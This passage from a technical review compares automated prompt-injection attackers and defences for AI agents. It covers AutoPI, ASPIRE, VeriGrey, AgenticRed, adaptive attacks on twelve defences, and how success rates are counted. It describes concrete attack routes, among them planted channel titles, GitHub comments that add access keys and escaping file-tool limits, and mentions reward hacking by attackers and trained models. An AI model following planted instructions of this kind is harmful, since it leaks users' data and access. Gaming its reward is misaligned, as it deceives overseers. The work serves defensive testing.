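Some of the successes in AutoPI's sample come from its seed and are copies of one template with different goals. Excluding the scenarios that the seed breaks, and with 132 successes each, AutoPI's full search averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner averaged 20.8. This is a better comparison of the searches themselves, but it still uses the same taxonomy, so it answers only part of the objection.

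The remaining check does not use PIAtlas labels. Damianakis and Psounis replaced each attack's goal with placeholders and measured the average distance between texts with two sentence encoders. One was the encoder from their PIAtlas work, which was instructed to focus on rhetorical strategy, and the other had no such instruction.

| Sample and encoder | AutoPI, full search | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|
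| All scenarios, PIAtlas encoder | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| All scenarios, second encoder | 0.48–0.50 | 0.53 |
| Scenarios the seed does not break, PIAtlas encoder | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Over all scenarios, the two attackers are about equally varied, and which one is more varied depends on the encoder. When the seed's scenarios are excluded, AutoPI is more varied with both encoders. *Climbing the Hill* looks much less varied with the PIAtlas encoder (0.32), but is in the same range as AutoPI with the second encoder. These distances reflect differences in wording as well as technique, so they are a fairly crude check.

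The three checks make it unlikely that AutoPI's lead comes only from the scoring. They support an advantage over PIMiner, but a smaller one than the difference between 31 and 22 techniques, and mainly on scenarios where the seed fails.

### IPI Arena and a more robust model

AutoPI did worse on diversity in the same comparison on IPI Arena. With eight successes each, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques, *Climbing the Hill* 13.5 and AutoPI's full search 8.8. AutoPI also reached fewer classes.

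The small sample explains some of this. PIMiner's successful injections averaged 5.2 technique labels each, against 1.6 for AutoPI's, so PIMiner collects techniques faster when there are few texts. PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo when the samples are reduced to eight successes, with 14.3 distinct techniques to AutoPI's 10.1, and AutoPI overtakes it only at about 60 successes. IPI Arena has 41 scenarios, so no attacker could reach that number. The generator also declined some of the goals and gave no usable line for 24% of AutoPI's sweep attempts. AutoPI's texts were farther apart on average than PIMiner's with both encoders.

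The attackers were closer in the number of scenarios they broke. PIMiner broke 16, *Climbing the Hill* 15 and AutoPI's full search 14. PIMiner's developers had built its library using 20 of the 41 scenarios. On the other 21, AutoPI broke ten, PIMiner nine and *Climbing the Hill* eight. These differences are too small to rank the attackers.

Results on IPI Arena also show how much refinement depends on the seed. When Damianakis and Psounis reused the AgentDojo template there, it broke none of the 41 scenarios. With 529 attempts, refining this seed broke 12 scenarios and the full search broke 14, so refinement no longer had the large advantage it had on AgentDojo. A tester who has no proven attack for an agent therefore has more reason to start with a sweep.

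None of the methods worked well against Claude Haiku 5.5. Damianakis and Psounis tested them on 97 AgentDojo scenarios, pairing each user task with one randomly selected injection task. The seed alone succeeded in four scenarios. AutoPI's full search raised this to six (6.2%) but took about 44,500 agent runs. Refining the seed also succeeded in six, while PIMiner and *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in five each.

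The abstract of the AutoPI paper describes these results as a 20% to 50% higher ASR than the other adaptive attackers. That is six successful scenarios against five, or six against four on the suites that *AutoDojo* supports. The budgets were also unequal, with up to 529 attempts per scenario for AutoPI, 100 for *Climbing the Hill*, 50 to 200 for PIMiner and 30 for *AutoDojo*. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes and those of *Climbing the Hill* covered four, but each count is based on only a few texts. All four of *AutoDojo*'s successes used the same text, which was the attacker's goal with nothing added.

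The low rates do not show that Haiku is safe from a stronger attacker. The generator was a mid-sized open model in every AutoPI run, and Damianakis and Psounis did not test whether a stronger one would find more attacks. They also excluded newer and larger targets, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of cost.

AutoPI's successful attacks are intended as training data for more resistant models, but the AutoPI work did not include training a defender on them. Variety may matter more for such training than it did for breaking scenarios. *Climbing the Hill* supplies about twice as many successes from a narrower range of techniques, and no experiment has compared what a model learns from each set.

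## Can a framework find weaknesses that no catalogue lists?

AutoPI and competing methods took the user's request and the attacker's goal from a benchmark and searched only for the wording of the attack. But an agent may also be vulnerable because of how its own tools and data connect, and a general list of techniques can't record those connections in advance.

Suppose the calendar assistant can also send email and save notes, which it rereads every morning. An invitation on Monday could lead it to save a false note, and on Thursday that note could lead it to email a private agenda to an outsider. A catalogue may well list forged notices and memory poisoning. But it can't show that this assistant's notes link its calendar to its email, because the link depends on the assistant rereading its notes, and another assistant with the same tools may never do so.

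*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) exploited a weakness of this kind in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Many of the agent's file tools worked only inside the project folder, but its command-line tool had no such limit. A planted instruction could therefore get the agent to use the command line to reach private keys elsewhere on the computer.

Existing benchmarks also leave parts of an agent almost untested. Shahriar and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on user queries and tool responses, and that few cover messages between agents or an agent's review of its own output.

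### How ASPIRE searches

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming engine from Google and Michigan State University that chooses what to attack as well as how. Before running any test, it reads the descriptions of the agent and its tools to identify where a stranger's text could appear, which tools read that text and which tools can change something. It then lists possible harms and injection methods, including both common methods and ones invented for that agent.

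ASPIRE then builds a behaviour graph, a map of the routes by which planted text might cause harm. A route runs from a data source, through the tool that reads it and the agent's planning, to an action and its effect. Each link has a status, such as untested, supported or blocked, which ASPIRE updates after every test. In one example from He and colleagues, the agent read the planted calendar text in all four tests and then sent an email in two. A confirmation step blocked one route, and a route into the agent's memory was still untested.

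Each test starts as a combination of a consequence, a method and an environment (the place where the text is planted). In the running example, the consequence would be an extra event on Friday, the method an imitated software notice, and the environment the invitation's description. Another model then writes the user's request and the planted text. Separating the two steps keeps the search from becoming endless rewording of one attack.

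Two models with different instructions, called experts, propose the tests. The exploring expert looks for harms that ASPIRE has not yet confirmed. The exploiting expert takes a confirmed harm and tries it through another source or with another method. Its instructions discourage repeating a combination that has already worked, since that would raise the success rate without revealing anything new. Each expert proposes up to eight tests per round for eight rounds, so a run has at most 128 tests.

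Fixed rules decide whether a test has confirmed a vulnerability. The harm must actually occur, and the record of the run must link it to the planted text. A language model can't overrule these rules, but it diagnoses why an attempt failed. For example, the agent may never have read the text, may have read and ignored it, or may have tried to act with an order number that doesn't exist. The diagnosis matters for the next attempt, because rewording the text won't help if the agent never opened the file.

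ASPIRE also keeps a memory across runs, which stores lessons about searching instead of attack texts. One lesson is to try a different source before a different method when the agent rejects text from one source as suspicious. The evidence for this lesson is stronger in Slack, where retries on the same source failed 23 times out of 23, than in Banking, where they failed 14 times out of 22. Memory raised ASR by about seven percentage points on each of two benchmarks, averaged over four attacker models.

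### AgentDyn, a less predictable workplace

The two benchmarks were AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, and its 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks make 560 scenarios. The average user task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent has to change its plan in response to what it finds. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring such changes.

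Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the user tasks without a defence. It completed none with the CaMeL defence, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data.

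Li and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDyn's attacks are weak against the newest models. ASPIRE used only the simulated workplaces from both benchmarks and supplied its own tasks and attacks.

### What ASPIRE found

The main target was a Gemini 3.7 Flash ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a single loop. When the same model was the attacker, ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests on AgentDojo and 37.8% on AgentDyn. With the other three attacker models, it succeeded in 24% to 27% on AgentDojo. But on AgentDyn, the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a success rate of 42.3%, higher than that of the supposedly strongest attacker, although its successes were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

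The comparison of exploring with exploiting that Damianakis and Psounis cite came from runs with only one of the experts. With both, ASPIRE had a higher ASR and found more unique combinations of consequence, method and environment:

| Experts used | Unique vulnerabilities | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |
| Exploring only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Exploiting only | 24 | 45.5% |

Most of the breadth comes from exploration. When run alone, the exploiting expert could work only with the candidates from the initial reading of the tools, so the design partly explains its low count.

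The total of 96 depends on how finely ASPIRE divides harms. Its map of the Banking workplace lists "complete account lockout takeover" and "unauthorized password reset" as separate consequences, but both involve changing the password with the same tool, and ASPIRE confirmed both through the same planted bill. A stricter count would probably merge them.

The 96 vulnerabilities ASPIRE found involve 43 consequences but only six injection methods. Its discoveries are therefore mostly new routes and harms, and measuring coverage by technique would miss most of them. A tester looking for new ways to persuade a model would learn less from ASPIRE.

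He and colleagues also report near-complete coverage of the agents' tools, at 98.4%. That figure is only for tools that read data. Coverage of the tools that act was much lower on AgentDyn:

| Tools involved in a successful attack | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that read data | 37 of 37 (100%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Tools that act | 25 of 27 (92.6%) | 27 of 63 (42.9%) |

The second row matters more for judging possible damage. He et al. attribute the low AgentDyn figure to actions that require several earlier steps. The other 36 tools may be safe, or ASPIRE may not have found a way to reach them.

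Two of the discoveries show what the search adds. In a simulated Slack workspace, ASPIRE put a false onboarding record in the title of a channel that contained no messages. The agent read the title while listing the channels and invited the outsider named there. In GitHub, an issue comment formatted like a configuration table led the agent to add an attacker's access key to the user's account. The key would give the attacker lasting access to all of the user's private repositories, even though the agent had been looking at only one.

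### Why the rival attackers scored near zero

He and colleagues ran three other attackers against the same agents: VeriGrey, an earlier attacker called AgentXploit, and a general-purpose attacking agent without ASPIRE's graph. None succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests. They conclude that optimising attack texts on fixed tasks is no longer enough against current agents.

The comparison is unequal because the rivals had to achieve a fixed goal while the agent worked on a fixed user task. ASPIRE chose its own goals and user requests, and could move on when the agent resisted. For some harms, such as placing an order or inviting someone to a repository, its instructions require the user's request to authorise that kind of action.

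In the Slack case, the user asked the agent to look for pending onboarding records and complete the remaining tasks. An agent that invites the person named in a false record has failed to check its source, which is a real weakness, but it has not abandoned the user's task to follow a stranger's instructions. The GitHub case is stronger evidence, because the user asked only for a check of the repository and any pull requests that needed processing.

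The attackers' developers also measure success differently, but this explains little of the gap. Zhang and colleagues count the share of injection tasks that VeriGrey achieves at least once in up to 100 runs per user task. If He and colleagues kept the 100-run limit, a 0.7% success rate means 0.7 successes per user task on average. Each user task has an average of 8.7 injection tasks, so that is at most about 8% by VeriGrey's measure. He and colleagues found that VeriGrey achieved 67.8% against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model therefore seems far more resistant to attacks on AgentDojo's fixed tasks. Running VeriGrey on ASPIRE's tasks, or ASPIRE on AgentDojo's, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the search, but He and colleagues report neither.

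The ASPIRE paper's test of the behaviour graph is also hard to interpret. Without the graph, ASPIRE's attack success rate fell to 0.0% in all seven workplaces, and the paper takes this as evidence that a model can't find these routes unaided. But the graph also holds information needed to build a valid test, such as which tool reads the planted text, so some tests without it may have failed before the agent saw any attack.

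Even ASPIRE's own rates are hard to compare with each other, because it chooses new tests as it learns. In AgentDojo's Workspace suite, its attack success rate rose from 35.4% to 47.7% when the agent was defended with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with special delimiters. He et al. suggest that clear refusals may have steered the search away from weak attacks sooner. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Spotlighting made the agent less safe.

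### Fuzzing an agent

Fuzzing is an older method of finding software faults that nobody has listed. A fuzzer alters an input many times and runs the program on each version. A greybox fuzzer also records part of what happens inside the program, and keeps any input that causes new behaviour, even if it reveals no fault. For ordinary software, it usually records which branches of the code ran. That record reveals little about an agent's behaviour, because much the same code runs whatever the model decides to do.

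Zhang and colleagues therefore record the sequence of tool calls. Suppose an altered invitation fails to add the "Balloon" event but makes the assistant search the user's contacts for the first time. VeriGrey would keep that invitation and alter it further. A model does the rewriting, and VeriGrey prompts it to present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task.

Against AgentDojo agents running on GPT-4.1, VeriGrey succeeded at least once on 70.7% of the injection tasks, compared with 37.7% for a fuzzer without its tool-call record or its link to the user's task. Removing only the tool-call record lowered VeriGrey's figure to 59.6%, and removing only the link lowered it to 44.0%. The link, a form of persuasion that a catalogue could list, therefore contributed more. The tool-call record helped most on the hardest injection tasks, where removing it cut the success rate from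 43.3% to 21.6%.

VeriGrey also shows that a test of recorded attacks may reveal little. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious "skills" from the public registry for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. With each of the three models tested, only one of the original skills worked. After up to 20 runs per skill, rewritten versions of all ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

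*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches more directly for dangerous connections. It finds tools whose code can do serious damage, for example by running a command, and works backwards to the tools that could supply them with data. In one such chain, the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and then executes it. Each step makes sense for an agent looking for a software patch, but together they could run a stranger's code. ChainFuzzer writes a user request that makes the agent follow the chain in five consecutive runs, and only then inserts an attack.

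ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. But in 225 of the 365, the user was the attacker. The other 140 started from outside content, as the calendar attack does, though ChainFuzzer had still engineered the user's request. The method also requires the tools' source code, so it is better suited to an agent's developers than to outside testers.

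### Automating the design of the attacker

One can also search for better attacking programs instead of individual attacks. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write several such programs in each generation. They tested the programs on a small set of harmful requests and added the best one to an archive, which GPT-5 used when writing the next generation. Within six generations, this produced a program that succeeded on 96% of a standard set of harmful requests against Llama 2 7B. The programs also worked on models not used in the search, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

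These attacks are single-message jailbreaks, and a judge model scores only the target's words, so the results are weak evidence of how agents act. The programs also relied heavily on known ideas. Against Llama 2, GPT-5 used attack templates in all ten generations and a known trick for suppressing refusals in eight. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse and attribute it to the published red-teaming research in GPT-5's training data. When they removed the stronger of the two human-designed programs from the starting archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. AgenticRed therefore seems to have relied on an implicit catalogue of attacks that GPT-5 had learned from published papers.

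### From a discovery to a test and a catalogue entry

For each vulnerability, ASPIRE records the route, the method, the harm and evidence from the run. Developers can turn this record into a regression test, which checks that a fixed fault does not return. For the Slack weakness, the test would keep the same workspace, channel title and user request, and a checker would look for new members. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new model version, prompt template or set of documents can change a product's behaviour without any change to its code, so the test should also run after those updates.

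An updated agent that happens not to list the channels will pass the test without having resisted anything, and the weakness may return with the next update. The test should therefore also record whether the agent read the planted text, as ASPIRE does when it diagnoses a failure. Runs in which the agent never read the text should count as inconclusive.

A catalogue entry has to be useful for agents with different tools, so its author must remove most of the details that a regression test keeps. A catalogue would probably split the Slack discovery into three parts: a goal (inviting an outsider), a means of delivery (the channel title), and a construction (the false onboarding record, which PIAtlas would probably class as structural spoofing). Each part might already be in a catalogue, but the combination that made this agent vulnerable would not be.

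A general entry for instructions hidden in titles would still help. The developers of a calendar assistant might decide to test event titles after reading it, but they would have to work out whether their assistant reads titles, what it can do afterwards, and which user requests would lead it to read a title and then act. The entry could make this easier by listing the conditions for the attack: a field that outsiders can write to, a tool that reads it, a tool that can cause the harm, and a user request that leads the agent to use both tools. Developers could then rule out the attack if a condition was missing, or recognise the same weakness in an agent whose tools have different names.

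## What does it show when an agent passes a catalogue's tests?

Suppose a tester runs the calendar assistant through 500 test cases from a catalogue, and the assistant never adds the "Balloon" event. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, which people could take to mean three different things.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant resists these attacks | Repeated runs of the same texts, a reliable checker, and proof that each attack could have worked |
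| It resists attacks of these kinds | New attacks from each class, by an attacker who revises them after each failure |
| It is safe in use | Tests of the finished product, with an estimate of how often attackers reach it and what they could do |

A catalogue run can support only the narrowest of these. Developers of defences have often claimed the middle one on the same evidence.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

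*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences used special prompts, training on example attacks, filters, or checks that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

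For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work from among gradients, reinforcement learning, search run by a language model, and human attackers. All the attackers worked in a loop in which they proposed a text, scored the result, kept the best candidates and revised them. The researchers kept each defence's original benchmark where they could, so the twelve results can't be used to rank the defences.

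These attackers had far more resources than someone sending a calendar invitation. The search could run the agent up to 800 times per scenario, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the text and another model scoring partial progress. When the target was a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score. More than 500 people entered a separate competition with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set the budgets high because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break.

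The table shows some of their results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's own template, and "search" is the share of scenarios broken within 800 runs.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
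| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who tested only with that attack could give any defence a perfect score. Some defences also did better against the search than the headline result suggests. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to about half, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would remove this difference. With Gemini, PIGuard also cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

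The study left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads outside text, because attacks on them would be certain to fail in most of the selected scenarios. Its results therefore do not show that every defence breaks.

On 29 scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, the search broke 69%, while the participants together broke all of them. The comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of them worked independently and the search had one try at each scenario. Still, a low attack success rate against one adaptive attacker doesn't show that the agent would resist others.

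### One filter, two very different results

*AutoDojo*, which Ma and colleagues built on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, makes adaptive testing much cheaper. In each round, six by default, a language model receives earlier injections ranked by how often they worked, proposes an explanation for the ranking, and writes one new injection. The model is not given the user's request, the agent's tool calls or the defence, and the same injection has to work across several user requests that lead the agent to read the same document. An outsider sending invitations would be in a fairly similar position.

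Ma and colleagues tested ten defences. One of them, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack when GPT-4o-mini was the agent, but *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded in only 4.6%.

Nasr and colleagues had succeeded in 71% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same filter in front of it. The models and task suites differ, but so do the attackers. The attacker behind the 4.6% figure got six rounds and a count of successes, while Nasr and colleagues' attacker got up to 800 runs and the filter's own scores. The 4.6% is a reasonable estimate of what an attack with few attempts and little feedback achieves, but a very poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do. Read alone, it would make the problem look nearly solved.

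A plateau in the success rate may reflect the attacker's method, so it does not prove that attacks have reached a limit. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, doubling the rounds from six to twelve raised *AutoDojo*'s ASR only from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving the optimiser more information, including the filter's scores, lowered the ASR to 23.4%, largely because the model optimised for getting past the filter and wrote texts that no longer changed the agent's behaviour.

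The result also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside text, which Ma and colleagues used to sort requests. "Change my address to this one" leaves nothing open, while "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the action itself open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 54% of cases where the action was open and 17% where the user had specified everything. The 54% is only 13 of 24 cases, all from four user tasks, and one of AgentDyn's three suites showed no such pattern. The direction still makes sense, so passing tests built on "summarise my week" is little evidence of how an assistant will behave when its owner tells it to "deal with my invitations".

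### What the IPI Arena percentages count

In the first IPI Arena competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) that Dziemian and colleagues counted in the main results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in all 37 scenarios. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants do not seem to have been running out of attacks.

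The scoring rule also lowers these percentages, because an attack counts as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action and its final reply meets certain criteria, mainly concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the reply criteria, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the attempts with a harmful action met the reply criteria. This implies that Opus took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published ASR. A company worried about deleted files would want the 2% figure, because it counts harmful actions regardless of the final reply.

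Success rates per attempt can even make a defended agent look less secure than an undefended one. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in one Slack scenario, and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter added. The filter can hardly have helped the attackers that much. The difference more likely comes from who tried each version and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked.

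Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to see how they transfer. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus.

A fixed test's difficulty depends heavily on where its attacks came from. Most of the attacks in this set were first found on weaker models. The 2.5% success rate against Opus is about 67 successes. If half of the 44 attacks first found on Opus worked again, they would account for a third of those successes, though the 44 make up under 2% of the set. The public release is a more extreme case. Its 95 attacks worked on Qwen but transferred to none of the closed models in the competition, so a near-zero score for one of those models is a result of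 how the set was built.

### How Anthropic combines the two kinds of test

Developers publish their results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has one section on an external benchmark for tool use and another on adaptive attackers, divided by the kind of work the agent does. Anthropic gives the reason in a more recent card, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis: "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Damianakis and Psounis add that Anthropic deliberately gives the attacker generous conditions in its adaptive tests for coding and computer use, which it runs alongside its IPI Arena replay.

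Published figures usually come with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Opus 5.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
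| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to measure progress from one model to the next. But they show that "Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection" is true for coding in that test and badly wrong for a graphical interface. Safeguards around the model lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%.

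On the benchmark in the last row, Opus 4.8 had reached 5.5% within 15 attempts, and the best model from another developer, Muse Spark, reached 16.5%. This is a large improvement. But if the benchmark replays prepared attacks, the 15 attempts are texts written in advance, not revisions by someone watching the results.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If the tests were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, because the upper bound after *n* tests with no successful attacks is about 3/*n*. This bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like those tested.

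### Four ways to get the number wrong

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although attacks on the Claude and GPT models still succeeded at least half the time. Suppose a developer collects 100 attacks that each succeeded once against an old model, replays them on a new model, and sees 50 succeed. As many might have succeeded in a second run against the old model, so the developer has to rerun them on the old model under the same conditions before concluding that the new one is better.

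**Judge error.** At very low attack success rates, a judge's mistakes can outnumber the real successes. If 20 of 10,000 runs are real successes (0.2%) and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 100 false successes will raise the measured rate to 1.2%. People can check the 120 flagged runs by hand. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among thousands of runs marked safe.

Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. One of their trained attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers also needed human judges for appeals in the competition, because AgentDojo's automatic evaluation sometimes failed.

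**Leakage.** A model may have trained on the attacks in the test. AgentDojo's template has been public since 2024, and Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, to support work on robustness. Training on these attacks is sensible, but a later model's score on them then partly measures memorization. *GPT-Red* also warns that models quickly overfit to the patterns in limited attack sets. The published results don't show how much this affects any particular score.

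The best protection against an agent having learned the catalogue's attacks is to test it on new ones, and each new round of a competition like IPI Arena supplies some. A tester with less money could reword a sample of the fixed attacks, keeping the goal and technique, and see whether the attack success rate rises sharply. If it does, the agent had learned the wording of the originals.

An agent may pass a test only because it is unable to carry out the attacker's goal. A script can show that the goal is possible with the available tools, but not that the agent can achieve it. A tester can check this by giving the agent the goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails this check in 30 of 100 scenarios and attacks succeed in seven of the other 70, excluding the 30 raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 7% to 10%.

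The reason an attack fails matters. Nasr and colleagues excluded some goals when testing the Protect AI filter, because it mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it. Excluding them was fair to the attacker, but the filter had prevented the theft by hiding the information from everybody. A defence can make an agent nearly useless in this way and still not be safe. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini with the Protect AI filter completed only one of 60 user tasks when no attack was present, yet *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded in 19.1% of cases.

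### Why fixed tests are still worth running

Fixed attacks are still useful because a failure is conclusive, even though a pass is hard to interpret. If a known text makes the assistant add the event, that proves the assistant is vulnerable.

Fixed tests are also cheap enough to run after every change, whereas a developer who updates a product every week will not repeat a three-week competition each time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 420 cases for fixed attacks but only 40 for adaptive ones because of the cost. But on one model, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks adapted.

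A catalogue also makes models easier to compare, because every model faces the same texts. In the IPI Arena replay, 45% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. An adaptive attacker would have written different texts for each model, and some of the gap could then have come from luck in finding attacks that worked. The models ranked in much the same order in the replay as in the live competition, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did relatively better in the replay.

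Many real attackers will copy published attacks, so blocking those attacks is useful. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider filters a limited but practical part of a defence.

Fixed attack sets and searches for new attacks work best together when the searches supply the sets. Ma and colleagues released their optimised injections, which other testers can now replay as a fixed set. The transfer results suggest choosing attacks that beat the most robust model available, since those are the ones that carry over to other models. The set will become a weaker test as developers train against it, so someone has to keep running the resource-intensive search.

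### What a result should state

A usable result for the calendar assistant could fit in a short table. All the figures below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3, reasoning on, input filter on, can create and delete events |
| Scenarios | 100, of which the assistant could carry out the attacker's goal in 94 when asked directly |
| Fixed attacks | 300 texts from all six PIAtlas classes, five runs each, mostly first found on weaker models |
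| Fixed result | 0.4% of runs succeeded, and 5 of 94 scenarios broke at least once |
| Adaptive attacker | Up to 100 attempts per scenario, sees the tool calls, one search per class |
| Adaptive result | 29 of 94 scenarios broken, 21 of them by structural spoofing |
| Checker | A program that reads the calendar, with all successes and 200 failures checked by hand |
| User tasks completed | 88% without attacks, 81% under attack |
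| Exposure in training | The developer trained on 120 of the 300 fixed texts |

The 0.4% is decent evidence that the assistant resists these texts. The evidence is stronger for the 180 it had not trained on, if the developer reports them separately. A persistent attacker could break at least the 29 scenarios, and the split by class shows where to look next.

Neither figure measures how safe the assistant is in use. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their filters, so they tested models without some of the protection that customers get. Tests of finished products are closer to what a buyer needs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one such test, a three-week public bug bounty for indirect injections against production agents. The developer would also have to say how many invitations from strangers the assistant reads each day and which changes it can make without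 asking its owner.

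## What turns a benchmark into an environment for training?

AgentDojo has most of what a single calendar test needs: simulated events, a slot for the planted text, and programs that check both tasks. Training repeats such tests many thousands of times and updates the model along the way, so small faults matter more. If a checker sometimes gives credit for a missing summary, a test score will be slightly wrong, but a model trained with that checker may learn to skip the summary.

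*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines an environment by its possible states, the way actions change them, the observations the agent receives and the reward. In the calendar example, the state is the full set of events, an observation is the list that the calendar tool returns, and the reward comes from the checkers. Training also needs several things that the formal definition leaves out:

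| Training needs | In the calendar example | What a catalogue supplies |
|---|---|---|
| State that software can reset | The same week of events before every run | Nothing |
| Many varied tasks | Other calendars, requests and tools | Attack goals and techniques, but no legitimate work |
| Fast runs | Thousands of calendars running side by side | Nothing |
| A place for the attack | The invitation's description field | Types of delivery, if it sorts by them |
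| Validity rules | The attacker may edit only that field | Definitions of each technique |
| A reward that is hard to game | Checks for the summary and for "Balloon" | A goal to check for, but no check |
| A held-out split | Some requests, goals and techniques reserved for testing | Labels to split by |

A catalogue also supplies starting examples, which an attacker may need before it can learn from rewards. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and an agent together, using a taxonomy of six attack categories and 13 subtypes. The attacker could not reliably write valid tasks at first, so Gemini 3 Flash turned about 10,000 ordinary tool-use tasks into attacks of specified kinds, and the attacker learned to imitate these before reinforcement learning began.

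A catalogue entry for a forged notice doesn't include a calendar for a model to act on, so if the model obeys the notice, there is no consequence to score.

### Why a benchmark runs out

Benchmarks contain few environments. AgentDojo has four, and *EnvScaler* (2026) counts two in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and eight in the multi-turn part of BFCL. Recent projects use software to generate larger collections, and *EnvSched* (2026) lists some with 85, 191 and 1,000 environments.

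*EnvFactory* (2026), which describes the collection of 85 environments, explains why developers write new ones for training. Live services are expensive to call, and language models that imitate tools make up results. A generated program can store the calendar, so an added event is still there when the assistant checks again.

Training also requires many more runs than testing. In *EnvScaler*, each reinforcement learning step uses 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, for up to 200 steps. That makes up to 102,400 runs, enough to go through AgentDojo's 949 scenarios about 108 times. At one minute per run, they would take 71 days if run one after another. This is why the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) treats a fast, reliable system for running environments as a precondition for large-scale agent training.

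Repeating the same scenarios also becomes less useful as the model improves. The common training method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) runs a task several times and compares each reward *R* with the group's average:

advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

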